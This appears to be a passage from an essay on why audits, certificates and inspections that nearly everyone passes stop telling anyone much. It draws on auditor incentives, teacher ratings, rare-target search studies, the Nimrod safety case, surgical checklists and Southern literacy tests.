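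Even if Delve is right that the auditors are responsible, a customer who relies on a report still needs to know what they checked. The company being examined wants the report quickly and at a low price, and it suffers little of the immediate harm if the work is poor. The MedCity News columnist argues that the same pressure affects other security certificates, and mentions firms that advertise certification in 90 days when it could otherwise take 6 to 18 months. An audit that sells for less than it costs to perform, as in Gujarat, is a stronger warning sign than a short timetable, which doesn't prove that anyone skipped the work.

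### Whether reputation keeps examiners honest

The usual defence of paid examiners is that they have a reputation to protect, because nobody will pay for a certificate that nobody trusts. Barnett (2011), in *Intermediaries Revisited*, thinks this is only partly true, because an established certifier's users can't easily leave. Switching is costly for them, and a new certifier needs time to earn their trust.

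If an accurate certificate is worth 100 a year to a user, and switching to an equally accurate competitor would cost 30, the established certifier can cut back on checking until its certificate is worth just over 70 without losing the user. Barnett expects even the most successful certifiers to let quality slip in this controlled way. He cites the credit rating agencies, which were slow to reflect the energy company Enron's insolvency in 2001 and misjudged complex securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

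He argues that reputation may be too weak. In California, reputation was strong but rewarded the wrong behaviour, because garages gained customers by passing their cars. An examiner has reason to build a name for accuracy only if people who want accuracy influence who gets the work. Some credit rating agencies are paid by the companies they rate, and others by investors. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared one agency of each kind. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

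Some auditors in Gujarat did good work under the old system. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, suggest that these auditors stayed in business because some clients could use an auditor's good reputation to keep the regulator away. Plants with better auditors received fewer costly penalties, and the auditors seem to have earned more, though the estimates are imprecise. Reputation had some effect because the regulator relied on the audits and could punish the plants, but it wasn't enough to make most audits reliable.

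*The Market for Liars* gives a theoretical reason why a few honest auditors may not make the rest honest. In its model, auditors with a good reputation refuse bribes and charge higher fees. The others accept bribes because even persistent refusal would not earn them a good reputation. As the share of honest auditors grows, the extra fee they can charge eventually falls, which weakens their reason to refuse bribes. Clients in such a market can choose either an honest or a dishonest audit.

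Changing when the examiner gets paid helps only a little. In 2008 New York's attorney general and the rating agencies agreed that companies would pay upfront, so an agency would not lose its fee for one unfavourable rating. The company could still take its next rating to another agency. Barnett sees more promise in nonprofit or member-owned certifiers, whose managers have less opportunity to profit from cutting corners. Most leading certifiers of consumer and industrial goods are organised in these ways, while virtually all the leading ones in finance had abandoned such structures in the years before the 2008 crisis. He acknowledges that this pattern alone doesn't justify making them compulsory. A nonprofit funded by fees from the people it examines can also lose income when it fails them, unless someone else chooses their examiner.

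## What a long run of passes does to examiners

American school principals have passed nearly every teacher they rate, even though they earn nothing by doing so and the teachers can't choose another principal to rate them. Money is therefore not the only pressure on an examiner. A long run of passes can itself weaken a test, because examiners find it harder to fail anyone, get worse at noticing faults they seldom see, and start to see the record as proof that nothing is wrong. Psychologists have shown the loss of attention in experiments. The evidence that failing people becomes harder comes from ratings and surveys, and the evidence for complacency comes mostly from accident investigations.

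### Failing one person in fifty

In the licence example, the fresh test failed 200 of 1,000 applicants, and 160 of them were not competent. A fail was moderate evidence of weakness. Since 40 competent people had failed too, anyone who did could plausibly blame a bad day. Now suppose the examiner begins to pass the doubtful cases and fails only the 20 worst. Nearly all of those 20 will be weak, and nobody will believe in the bad day. (The leaked test also produced few fails, but luck decided some of them, so a fail there became weaker evidence.)

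When fewer candidates fail, those who do look much worse. If ability follows a bell curve and the examiner ranks everyone correctly, the average person in the bottom fifth is 1.75 standard deviations below the average of the rest. For the bottom fiftieth, the difference is about 2.5. The difference in the chance of being competent grows less. When 200 of 1,000 candidates fail, 95% of those who pass are competent, compared with 20% of those who fail, a gap of 75 points. When only the worst 20 fail, the gap is about 82 points. Because a rare fail makes a candidate look so much worse, that candidate has more reason to appeal or to complain to the examiner's superiors.

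An examiner who fails a candidate has to deal with the complaint, while the benefit of a correct fail goes mostly to strangers. This tempts examiners to pass a few more borderline candidates, which makes the remaining fails look even worse. The standard can fall in small steps. If an examiner starts with 200 fails a year and each year passes the best tenth of those who would have failed the year before, only about 20 will fail after 22 years, though the number of passes never rises by more than 20 in a year.

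An examiner can resist the effect of a long run of passes. Robert Clarke, a judge, failed 12 prisoners in Hertfordshire, where nobody had failed just before he arrived. But a judge had less to fear from an angry candidate than most examiners do.

### What principals think and what they write down

*The Widget Effect* (Weisberg, Sexton and colleagues, 2009) examined how 12 school districts in four American states evaluated their teachers. It used more than 40,000 evaluation records and surveys of over 15,000 teachers and 1,300 principals (TNTP, *Nation's Schools Failing to Assess Teacher Effectiveness, Treating Teachers as Interchangeable Parts*). Fewer than 1% of teachers received an unsatisfactory rating, even in schools whose pupils missed basic academic standards year after year. In districts with only two ratings, 99 teachers passed for every one who failed (Chalkbeat, 2009). Many districts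 relied on at most a handful of classroom visits, each under an hour and some as short as 15 minutes.

In the same surveys, 81% of administrators and 58% of teachers said that at least one of their tenured colleagues performed poorly. The true rate could still have been only about twice the recorded one, since one poor teacher in a school of 50 is 2% of the staff. The National Education Policy Center objected that the report did not describe how the districts were sampled or how many people answered the surveys, which makes it hard to know whether the 12 districts were typical.

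The report nevertheless helped to start a wave of reform. In *Revisiting The Widget Effect*, Kraft and Gilmour (2017) collected ratings from 24 states that had overhauled their systems. In the vast majority, the share of teachers with the lowest rating, Unsatisfactory, was still below 1%. States varied much more in their use of the other grades, rating between 0.7% and 28.7% of teachers below Proficient and between 6% and 62% above it. It seems that some evaluators would mark a teacher as below standard if the scale offered a gentler way to do it. Overall, according to Dee, James and Wyckoff (2021), most states still rated roughly 95% of teachers effective or better.

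Kraft and Gilmour also asked evaluators in one urban district what they privately thought of their staff. Fewer than a third of the teachers whom principals considered ineffective were formally rated that way, according to Brown University (2017), where Kraft teaches. The rest, more than two-thirds, passed. Even if every effective teacher passed, an effective teacher was less than 1.5 times as likely to pass as an ineffective one. The likelihood ratio was also at most 1.5 for the Gujarat factories that hired their own auditors, where the auditor stood to lose a client. Principals' private opinions can be mistaken, so the district's figures measure how far the formal ratings reflected those opinions, not how well they tracked good teaching.

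The reasons evaluators gave fit the idea that failing someone makes trouble for the evaluator. The Fordham Institute mentions the discomfort of telling a teacher that she isn't performing well, and a worry that low ratings would fall disproportionately on nonwhite teachers. Kraft partly blamed top-down state reforms that were introduced in a hurry with too few resources. A principal also gains little by giving a low rating. According to Fronteras Desk's *What's The Disconnect Between Teacher Evaluations, School Performance?*, half of the districts in the 2009 report had not dismissed a single teacher for poor performance in five years, so a principal who gave the lowest rating could expect to be working with the same teacher the following autumn.

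Oxford's fellows examined strictly when they used the examination to choose a colleague. Principals also have to work with the teachers they evaluate, but they have already formed an opinion of each teacher by working with her, so they learn nothing new from the evaluation form. The form matters mainly to the district and to parents, who haven't seen the lessons.

None of this proves that failing a teacher became harder *because* fails were rare. Discomfort and lack of time would discourage low ratings even in a district where a fifth of teachers got them. To separate the effect of rarity from these other causes, a researcher would need to follow the same evaluators while the fail rate changed for some outside reason. The reforms might have created those conditions, but in most states the lowest rating stayed as rare as before.

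### An A in nearly every window

A restaurant's hygiene grade is more public than a teacher's rating, because the owner has to display it to customers. Diners may not think much about a B if a third of the restaurants on the street have one. But if all the others have an A, the B could drive customers away, so the owner has good reason to argue with the inspector.

Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten American jurisdictions, focusing mainly on San Diego and New York. He describes two ways a grade can lose its meaning. In San Diego the problem was "inflation", where nearly every restaurant gets an A. In New York it was "noise", where inspections showed little consistency and a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean the restaurant would be later. Ho found no discernible reduction in foodborne illness after New York introduced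 letter grades in 2010.

New York inspectors spent time on disputes over grades when they could have been inspecting places with greater health hazards. This is direct evidence that low grades create extra work for examiners, although it comes from the city whose main problem was noisy scores. It doesn't show that restaurateurs fight harder where a B is rarer. Noisy scores would invite disputes in any case, since an owner with a bad result can reasonably hope for a better one from another inspector.

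*Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* is more favourable to New York, presenting evidence that the policy led restaurants to comply better with food safety rules and reduced the fines they paid. However, the improvement was in inspection scores, whose consistency Ho doubts. Illness rates would be better evidence. In the best-known result of that kind, an earlier study credited restaurant grades in Los Angeles with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the effect did not hold up once they had improved the data and the method.

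### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

Even an examiner who is willing to fail bad candidates has to notice them, which is harder when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures of other objects, roughly as an airport screener looks for a knife in a suitcase. They could look at each picture for as long as they liked. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

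Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people learn how long to keep searching. Each time someone correctly answers that nothing is there, their next search gets a little shorter. After a few hundred empty pictures, they give up in less time than it usually takes to find a tool.

The misses also have a more defensible reason. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray is 20 times as likely if the patient has a tumour as if she doesn't. In a clinic where half of all patients have tumours, a patient with this shadow has about a 95% chance of having one. In a clinic where one patient in a hundred does, the chance is about 17%, so a sensible radiologist there will need stronger evidence before calling the shadow a tumour. This is dangerous because missing a tumour is much worse than taking a second look.

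These misses are a problem for a certificate because they barely affect the pass rate. In the earlier example, where 1% of a city's lifts have a failing cable, an inspector who misses three in ten bad cables passes 99.3% of the lifts, compared with 99% for a perfect inspector. The likelihood ratio of a pass drops from infinity to 3.3 (assuming that every sound lift passes), but in the city's records the lifts appear to have improved slightly. If the inspectors then expect even fewer faults, they may look even less carefully.

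### Was it only a slip of the finger?

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suspected that the searchers often saw the tool but had already pressed the wrong key. They repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who each searched 1,400 pictures for a tool and pressed one key if it was there and another if it wasn't. Half of them could press a third key during the next picture to reverse their last answer.

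| Pictures containing a tool | Missed, Wolfe and colleagues | Missed, Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | Missed, Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | not reported here | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | not tested | 31% | 10% |
| 1% | 30% | not tested | not tested |

People who could correct their answers missed about as many rare tools at first (27%) as people who couldn't, but caught most of these mistakes a moment later. Nearly all the corrections (94%) were of missed tools. People without the correction key slowed down on the picture after a miss, although nobody had told them they were wrong, which suggests that they often knew they had made a mistake.

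The objection is good, but the experiment was small. With corrections allowed, the miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% as tools became rarer. That difference was not statistically significant, but with only ten people in the group, only a large difference would have been. Fleck and Mitroff also mention that when other researchers penalised people for answering too fast, those people still missed many of the rare targets, which hasty key presses don't explain well.

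Later work found that the problem starts before anyone presses a key. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* show that people look at fewer of the objects in a picture when targets are rare, and they can't correct a mistake about an object they haven't looked at. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 members of the public, attributes most of the misses to drifting attention. Slips of the finger, short searches and mind wandering could all contribute, in proportions that depend on the task.

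### Radiologists and airport screeners

Fleck and Mitroff did not expect the keyboard slips in their experiment to matter much in hospitals. A radiologist reads fewer than 100 scans a day and spends 30 to 90 seconds on each, compared with under three seconds per picture in the experiment. An earlier laboratory study of radiologists had also found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested the idea in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal screening work of 14 breast radiologists at a large hospital. They added them slowly enough that cancers rose only from about 0.3% of cases to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. Months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session of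 about three hours, in which half of the cases had cancer.

| | Normal clinic work (about 1% cancers) | Test session (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged for follow-up | 20% | 27% |
| Likelihood ratio of a clear result | 2.7 | 6.1 |

The last row treats a clear result as a pass and a healthy patient as a good candidate. In the clinic, 80% of healthy cases and 30% of cancers came back clear, a ratio of 2.7. Both settings used the same mammograms and drew readers from the same group, but a clear result was less than half as strong a sign of health in the clinic.

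In the test session, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible. The earlier laboratory study is consistent with this result because it measured how well radiologists could tell sick patients from healthy ones across all possible thresholds. That ability can stay the same even when radiologists require more evidence before reporting disease.

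Evans and colleagues could not make the two settings identical. They argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the gap. They also acknowledge that findings in the test session had no effect on anyone's treatment. A radiologist who doesn't have to worry about frightening a healthy woman may flag more cases. This difference in caution probably accounts for some of the gap between 12% and 30%, but the study can't show how much.

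Trained airport screeners also miss rare targets, as Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013). According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers examined five sets of X-rayed bags. Guns, knives and bombs were common only in the fourth set, where the officers were better at finding them. They stayed better in the fifth set, when weapons were rare again. The frequent threats may have kept them alert, or they may just have had more practice by then.

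Examiners can miss a fault because it is rare, even if they fail plenty of candidates for other reasons. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden object. They found 92% of the objects that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare objects may also have been harder to recognise. A vehicle inspector who rejects worn tyres every day could similarly overlook a cracked steering joint because such cracks are rare.

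Rarity can't explain everything that examiners miss. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, far higher than rarity produced in Wolfe's experiments, and a weapon is hard to spot in a cluttered bag or from an odd angle however often weapons appear. Rarity also doesn't always make people less ready to raise the alarm. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compares missing rare targets with an opposite tendency, in which people broaden a category as clear examples of it become scarce. An inspector who hasn't seen a filthy kitchen for years might start to fail slightly untidy ones. Cox is interested in the role of feedback, which inspectors tend to lack because a fault they missed may not come to light for years, if ever. Planting known faults among the real cases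 is one way to provide it.

All of these experiments involve searching for something visible. The results apply well to inspecting X-rays, lifts and kitchens, but less obviously to a principal watching a lesson or a judge listening to a prisoner read.

### Thirty years of flying

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The year before, the Nimrod had received a new safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case was meant to find and deal with dangers such as fire before they killed anyone.

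The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that the safety case "was a lamentable job from start to finish", full of errors, and that it missed the main dangers. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn it up, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. A lack of time can't explain the errors, since the work took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books.

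Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod's safety case was undermined by a widespread assumption among those involved that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In his executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he wrote that drawing up the safety case therefore became a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that this belief also shaped the method. The compilers went through old design data and other historical documents to show that the aircraft was safe, work that Haddon-Cave compared to archaeology. They did not search afresh for ways it might be unsafe, and the old documents were unlikely to reveal a danger that nobody had noticed at the time.

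Thirty years of flying without a fatal fire is evidence that an aircraft type is safe, but it is weaker evidence than people tend to assume. If a type has a fatal fire once every ten years on average, the chance of none in 30 years is *e*⁻³, or about 5%. If the average is one every 30 years, the chance is *e*⁻¹, or about 37%. A type with no fatal fires in 30 years therefore probably doesn't average one every decade, but it could easily average one every 30 years. The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but it can change as aircraft age and their owners modify them.

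A long series of passed inspections can be even weaker evidence. If inspectors miss a fault 30% of the time by chance, fewer than 3% of such faults will survive three inspections. But if they miss it because nobody looks behind a certain panel, ten passes are no better evidence than one that the fault is absent. A regulator with few inspectors can still reasonably visit a factory less often when its record is clean, but inspectors who do visit make a mistake if they base their findings on that record.

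An independent adviser should have caught this. Haddon-Cave wrote that QinetiQ and the ministry "did not ask some intelligent questions", and that the ministry had outsourced its thinking to BAE Systems along with the work. He assigned "substantial responsibility" for the failed safety case to BAE Systems and a share of it to QinetiQ. An adviser who also takes the aircraft's safety for granted does not provide an independent check. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes BAE Systems as saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", and QinetiQ as promising to learn from the report.

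The *London Review of Books* connects the case with the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation gets used to departures from its own standards because nothing has yet gone wrong. Haddon-Cave also compared the Nimrod with other major accidents. The weakness of such comparisons is that investigators study the organisations that had accidents. Plenty of others probably believed that their equipment was safe anyway, filled in the forms and never had a fire, so nobody commissioned a review of them. The Nimrod case also had several causes. The ministry's own team helped to write the document the ministry would rely on, and the company that did much of the work was the ministry's contractor. A single case can't show how good the analysis would have been if the same people had worked on a new aircraft with no record to reassure them.

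Haddon-Cave recommended changing the name to "Risk Case" to remind writers to look for what could go wrong. He also proposed six principles, which Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists under the acronym SHAPED. A Risk Case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Most of these concern length and clarity, which makes sense if nobody reads a document that took four years to write. "Home-grown" is a response to outsourced thinking, since people who operate an aircraft are more likely to question a document they had to write themselves.

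Risktec, a safety consultancy, points out that the armed forces had required safety cases only since 2002, and that industries with a longer history of them had struggled with similar problems. It concludes that a safety case is worthless unless safety is already part of engineering and operations. In a later statement about The Nimrod Review, Haddon-Cave praised the ministry for responding quickly and thoroughly, and said he looked forward to seeing its plan carried out in full. His praise came too early to show whether the next safety cases would be better.

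## Why tests that no longer sort candidates are kept

After the Nimrod crash, Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep producing safety cases but improve them. Many organisations, however, keep an uninformative test without expecting it to improve. Even if nobody can learn anything about a candidate from a pass, the test may still make the organisation look properly run, give an official the power to decide whom to admit, or protect somebody from blame when things go wrong.

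### Looking properly run

Organisations often have many rules and departments with little connection to the work people do. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed that organisations adopt formal rules partly because outsiders regard them as the proper way to operate, and not only to coordinate complicated work, as was usually thought. A hospital or school that follows these rules finds it easier to get money and is more likely to survive, whether or not the rules improve its work.

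The rules often fit the work badly, as when a compulsory curriculum does not suit the pupils in a particular class. Close checks would mostly produce a public record of failures, so managers avoid them. The result is decoupling, a lasting gap between what an organisation does on paper and what it does in practice. Inspections continue in a form that is unlikely to discover anything, and everyone assumes that everyone else is competent and honest. Meyer and Rowan call this the logic of confidence. They also found it outside organisations, among accrediting agencies and governments that accept credentials without checking them.

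Tests that no longer sort candidates are likely to be kept most often where quality is hard to see. Customers and governments can find defects in a car more easily than they can show that a high school graduate hasn't learned what the diploma certifies. People also want certificates most when quality is hard to see.

The theory also explains why insiders who know that a test is meaningless rarely abolish it. A school that dropped its inspections would have to prove its quality in some other way, which it may not be able to do. If the head admitted that the inspections were meaningless, the school would lose standing, and even a promise of reform would imply that the current system doesn't work.

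Meyer and Rowan presented arguments and examples, not measurements. They suggested ways to test the theory, such as checking whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections. The theory needs such tests because it could otherwise explain almost anything. A defender can say that an organisation that inspects its work closely must depend on efficiency, and that one that doesn't must depend on appearances. Meyer and Rowan also declined to say whether decoupling is harmful overall. People who feel trusted may work harder to justify that trust, and a teacher whom nobody inspects can still teach well.

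Michael Power, a professor of accounting, applied similar ideas to Britain in his book *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors who visit a hospital for a few days can't judge its medical care directly, so they check whether it has a system for monitoring its own quality. If 80% of good hospitals and 60% of poor ones have such a system, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 (80/60), even when auditors never make a mistake about the system. Power also worried about the opposite of decoupling, in which audits change the work because staff spend their time producing things an auditor can check.

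### The same certificate for different amounts of effort

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation should manage its effect on the environment. It covers procedures and sets no limit on pollution, so two factories with very different emissions can both hold the certificate. (ISO/IEC 42001, a later standard for organisations that develop or use AI, is also about management procedures.)

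Yin and Schmeidler (2008), in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, surveyed 3,196 holders of the certificate in the United States and received 421 replies. About 40% of the facilities said they had integrated the standard into their daily operations to a large extent. About 32% had done so to a medium or lesser extent, including almost 11% that had made little or no effort. The true share that made little effort may be higher, because the respondents were environmental managers, who had reason to make the certificate look worthwhile, and managers who had lost interest in it probably ignored the survey.

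Facilities that had integrated the standard more fully reported larger environmental improvements, though the correlation was a modest 0.30. The same manager usually rated both the integration and the improvements, so an optimist would have rated both highly. Yin and Schmeidler ran a statistical check for this problem and found no sign of it. Official pollution records would have been more convincing, and they had planned to use them, but most respondents left out the identification number needed to find them.

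Other researchers compared certified facilities with uncertified ones and found no significant overall difference in environmental performance. Only the certified facilities that had implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether a facility is one of them.

This mixture may be why studies of the certificate have had contradictory results. Yin and Schmeidler list several in which it improved environmental performance and several in which it added little or nothing. If 40% of certified facilities cut their pollution by 10% and the rest change nothing, the average cut is 4%. A small study could easily miss an effect of that size, while a study that happened to include a larger share of the facilities that made cuts would find a larger effect.

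A factory that files the procedures in a drawer without following them has a gap between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish this from a gap between means and ends, where staff follow the procedures but the procedures do little for their intended purpose. They argue that demands for accountability and transparency are pushing organisations to do what their policies say. If so, fewer organisations should ignore their procedures, but this pressure does not make the procedures themselves more useful.

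An inspector needs a different method for each gap. By visiting unannounced, an inspector can discover that nobody follows the procedure. If people follow the procedure but it is pointless, the inspector will find everything in order, so someone has to measure the pollution itself.

### Ticked boxes in operating theatres

Surgical teams go through the 19 items on the World Health Organization's surgical checklist aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the theatre. They confirm, for example, the patient's identity and whether antibiotics have been given. A trial in eight hospitals around the world, published in 2009, compared about 3,700 patients treated before the hospitals adopted the checklist with about 4,000 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11% to 7%.

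The Canadian province of Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported almost universal use. A study published in 2014 covered 101 of these hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. Neither deaths nor complications fell significantly:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight-hospital trial | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Deaths within 30 days, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
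| Complications, eight-hospital trial | 11% | 7% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The Ontario study was large enough to rule out a benefit as large as the one in the trial. It covered about 100,000 operations in each period, so halving the death rate would have prevented about 350 deaths, too many to be masked by random variation. But the study could have missed a 10% reduction, which would still be well worth having.

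One explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without going through the list. This happened in children's surgery at an American hospital, where the pre-incision part of the checklist was marked as complete for every operation. Observers watched 142 of these operations and found that teams carried out an average of four of the 13 items, and never all of them. A tick in those records had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, because every operation had one. But this was a single hospital, and nobody made the same comparison across Ontario.

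Surgical teams may instead have used the checklist properly, with little effect. Ontario's death rate was already less than half that of the trial hospitals, so its teams may have had fewer mistakes to prevent. The 2009 trial could also have overstated the benefit. It had no separate control group, and its hospitals had volunteered, trained their staff and knew that researchers were watching. Bromley and Powell's distinction affects what hospitals should do. If teams were skipping items, hospitals should get them to use the list, but if they were already using it, more pressure would only waste their time.

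### Literacy tests for voters

The operating teams in the American hospital had little to gain from a test that separated good work from bad. Voter registrars in the American South had a more sinister reason to keep a poor test, because it let them decide who could vote. The Constitution barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race, so from 1890 several southern states adopted literacy requirements that officially applied to everyone.

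In Louisiana, an applicant for voter registration could be asked to interpret any clause of the state or federal constitution. The registrar picked the clause and decided whether the answer was good enough. Court records show that registrars rejected Black applicants who had given sensible explanations, while the test was a formality for white applicants, one of whom passed by writing "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH".

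White and Black applicants officially took the same test, so combined figures for all applicants can be misleading. In an invented example, a registrar passes 95% of white applicants and 5% of Black applicants, regardless of whether they can read. More of the white applicants can read because the state has given them better schools.

| | White applicants | Black applicants | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
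| Can read | 720 (684 pass) | 120 (6 pass) | 840 (690 pass) |
| Can't read | 80 (76 pass) | 80 (4 pass) | 160 (80 pass) |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

Of the applicants who can read, 82% pass, compared with 50% of those who can't, so the registrar could claim that the test favours literate people. But among applicants of the same race, a pass is no evidence of literacy. It is very strong evidence of race, since a white applicant is 19 times as likely to pass as a Black one.

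In *Louisiana v. United States* (March 1965), the US Supreme Court found that the law behind the Louisiana test gave registrars no objective standard, and called the requirement "not a test but a trap". Louisiana had adopted a new citizenship test in 1962, but even if registrars marked it fairly, white voters who had already registered under the lenient treatment would never have to take it. The Court therefore barred the new test in 21 parishes (Louisiana's counties) until all voters there had to register again.

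On the same day, in *United States v. Mississippi*, the Court allowed the federal government to sue the state over its registration laws. Mississippi had made its test harder in 1954 and exempted everyone already registered, most of whom were white. The Court held that the government's accusations would amount to illegal discrimination if proved. It did not decide whether they were true, because a lower court had dismissed the case before trial.

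Suing one state at a time was slow. The Voting Rights Act, passed in August 1965, suspended literacy tests in states and counties that had used them and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in the 1964 presidential election. Congress extended the ban to the whole country in 1970 and made it permanent in 1975. In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7% before the Act to about 60% in 1967. The Act also sent federal officials to register voters, and civil rights groups ran registration drives, so ending the test was not the only cause of the increase.

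A test can be useful to an examiner because it lets him keep his real reasons out of the record. A Louisiana registrar who openly refused to register voters because they were Black would have been breaking the law. With a test, he could write that they had failed to interpret a clause of the constitution. English judges had used the same kind of discretion to show mercy when they administered the neck verse, a reading test that could save a convicted person from hanging.

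### Training that nobody had time to give

Officers in the US Army routinely certify that their soldiers have completed compulsory training. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), an Army War College study, describes why many of these statements can't be true. In 2002, Wong found that company commanders were required to provide 297 days of training but had only 256 days available. In 2012, the Army's inspector general found that companies in the cycle that prepares units for deployment could not finish all their compulsory training and administrative tasks at any of the 16 locations he inspected.

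Commanders could seldom report that they had fallen short, so they complied on paper. One captain recalled that a squad of nine would have its smartest member take an online course nine times so that everyone got a certificate. When another unit had to provide its quarterly training on preventing sexual assault while deployed, headquarters radioed the platoons, told them to gather round and said, "Don't touch girls." Officers also invented dates for counselling sessions that had never taken place, making sure none fell on a weekend.

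Pentagon staff officers who received the certificates told Wong and Gerras that they didn't trust the data, and one said he had sent in false reports himself when he served in a unit. Wong and Gerras call this arrangement "mutually agreed deception". If every unit always reports full compliance, the reports contain no information, and headquarters could stop requesting them to save everyone time.

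Headquarters keeps all the training compulsory partly because cutting the list would mean telling someone that their concern is not a priority. Wong and Gerras add that this gives the Army "plausible deniability" if something goes wrong, because it can show that it ordered the training and that an officer signed for it. Meyer and Rowan had likewise written decades earlier that using accepted techniques helps an organisation avoid claims of negligence.

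Fear of blame also explains why such requirements accumulate. If an army of 500,000 adds a one-hour course, the course takes up 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work by one person. Nobody has to answer for that loss, because each soldier gives up only an hour. But an official who cancels a course on road safety can expect questions when a soldier next dies in a crash, even if the course never prevented any crashes.

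Wong and Gerras can't say what share of reports are false. They talked with scores of officers, who were not a random sample, and pressed those who gave evasive answers. But officers had good reason to deny lying, and many did at first. They usually took about 20 minutes to begin admitting that they bent the truth. A War College study in 1970 had already found that inaccurate reporting was rampant at every rank it sampled.

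Many officers believed they lied only about pointless requirements, but they disagreed about which ones were pointless. Some thought it acceptable not to report that a soldier had fired a weapon by accident, while others considered this a serious breach of discipline. One captain described changing the recorded distance between a lieutenant and a bomb blast. The true distance could have led the Army to evacuate the lieutenant for a possible brain injury, and the captain feared that his soldiers would die without a leader. His reason was serious, but the form existed to protect people in the lieutenant's position. A doctor who later relied on it could not have known that officers felt free to falsify it.

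### What a weak test can still do

Preparing for a test may change a company even if the test is easy to pass. In 2010, the economists David Levine and Michael Toffel published a comparison of nearly 1,000 Californian companies that had adopted ISO 9001, a quality management standard closely related to ISO 14001, with similar companies that had not. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business. Among the survivors, sales, employment and average pay grew faster at the adopters, and their injury rates fell slightly, although the total cost of injuries did not.

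Faster growth and better survival do not prove that the standard improved how the companies worked. Some large customers buy only from certified suppliers, so a certificate could bring in business even if the company's work hadn't improved, and Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that organisations which follow accepted rules will survive longer whether or not the rules work. Companies may also have applied because they were already planning to expand. The injury figures are more useful for judging the standard, because a certificate's appeal to customers doesn't make a factory safer. They are evidence of a small improvement at most, but also evidence against the fear that documenting every routine would make work more dangerous.

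The other defence is that a weak test can deter bad behaviour. Suppose a factory would save $10,000 by ignoring a safety rule but lose $200,000 if an auditor caught it. The factory does better to obey if the chance of being caught is above 5%. An audit that catches one violator in ten and passes every honest factory has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 (1/0.9), so customers learn almost nothing from a pass. Yet the factory will obey, because the average loss from being caught, $20,000, is more than the $10,000 it would save.

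In this example, the audit deters only factories that would save less than $20,000 by breaking the rule. Those that would save more will still break it, and they may be the most dangerous. But gross violations are usually easier to spot. An inspector who overlooks a worn brake pad will probably notice that a car has no brakes, so a lax inspection can keep the worst cars off the road while revealing little about the rest. This is the strongest reason to hesitate before abolishing a test that nearly everyone passes.

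However, a test deters people only if they might fail it. The records at the American children's hospital showed a completed checklist for every operation, even when the team had skipped most of the items. A surgeon tempted to skip the list therefore had no reason to fear that the records would show it.

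## Ways of keeping a test informative and what trials of them found

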